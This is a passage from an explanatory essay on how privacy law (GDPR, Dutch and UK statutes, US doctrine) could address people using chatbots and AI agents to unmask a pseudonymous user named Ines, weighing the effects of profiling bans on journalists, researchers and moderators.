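The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover a former partner who has a chatbot investigate Ines and keeps the result to himself. He loses the exemption if he publishes the result for anyone to read. The company that runs the chatbot can't claim the exemption, so a regulator could act against the company even when it can't act against him.

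In Europe, brokers that collect personal data from public pages generally have to tell the people concerned, unless that would take disproportionate effort. These rules are hard to enforce abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The US company, which had built a face-recognition database from online photographs, denied that the GDPR applied to it. California lets residents ask registered brokers to delete their data, but its definition of personal information excludes much of what people have made public themselves. A broker could argue that this exclusion covers Ines's posts.

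Less of this law applies to governments. EU police work under a separate directive, and national security is outside the GDPR. Privacy International found that the UK still exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its own rules. In the US, an agency that buys data from a broker can argue that it hasn't carried out a search.

### Should the law restrict profiling itself?

Most of these rules apply when someone demands records, handles data as a business or publishes what they have found. A stalker may not need to do any of these. People who want to restrict profiling argue that the danger begins when he learns where Ines lives, and that a law should apply before he uses that information. The Netherlands has had such a law since January 2024, which makes it a crime to obtain or spread someone's identifying details in order to frighten them, seriously harass them or obstruct them in their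 work. The maximum sentence is two years.

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. That might cover interviews that a company had redacted. It probably wouldn't cover Ines's posts, because she chose the pseudonym herself and no organisation had removed her name.

Broader bans could restrict journalists, because a reporter who suspects that a senior official runs an abusive anonymous account has to use much the same methods as a stalker. Officials could also use a ban against their critics. One of the users on EFF's list had posted publicly available address information about an ICE officer, so a law that protected Ines's address might have helped the government pursue that user. The GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for journalism, but a regulator or court must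 decide whether a pseudonymous blogger qualifies.

Researchers need to link accounts to find out how exposed people are, and almost every experiment on the subject has done so. The UK offence has a defence for people who test whether de-identification works, if they report their findings promptly. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes a wider difficulty, which is that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. The Digital Omnibus proposal would put the first such definition in the GDPR. A narrow definition might protect a university team but not the hobbyists who showed Hacker News users how easy their old accounts were to find.

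A ban on profiling could also hinder moderators looking for banned users, or a woman who receives anonymous threats and wants to compare them with her former partner's posts before she goes to the police. A law could allow linking only after a specific complaint, though somebody would have to judge which complaints were genuine.

In the US, a general ban might not survive a constitutional challenge. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing what individual doctors prescribed. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A law limited to people who intend to threaten or harass someone would be easier to defend.

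Any such law would be hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because he can use it without anyone else knowing what he asks. The businesses that supply his data are easier to find. Regulators could restrict the commercial databases that Paleka and colleagues' agent used without having to detect each search.
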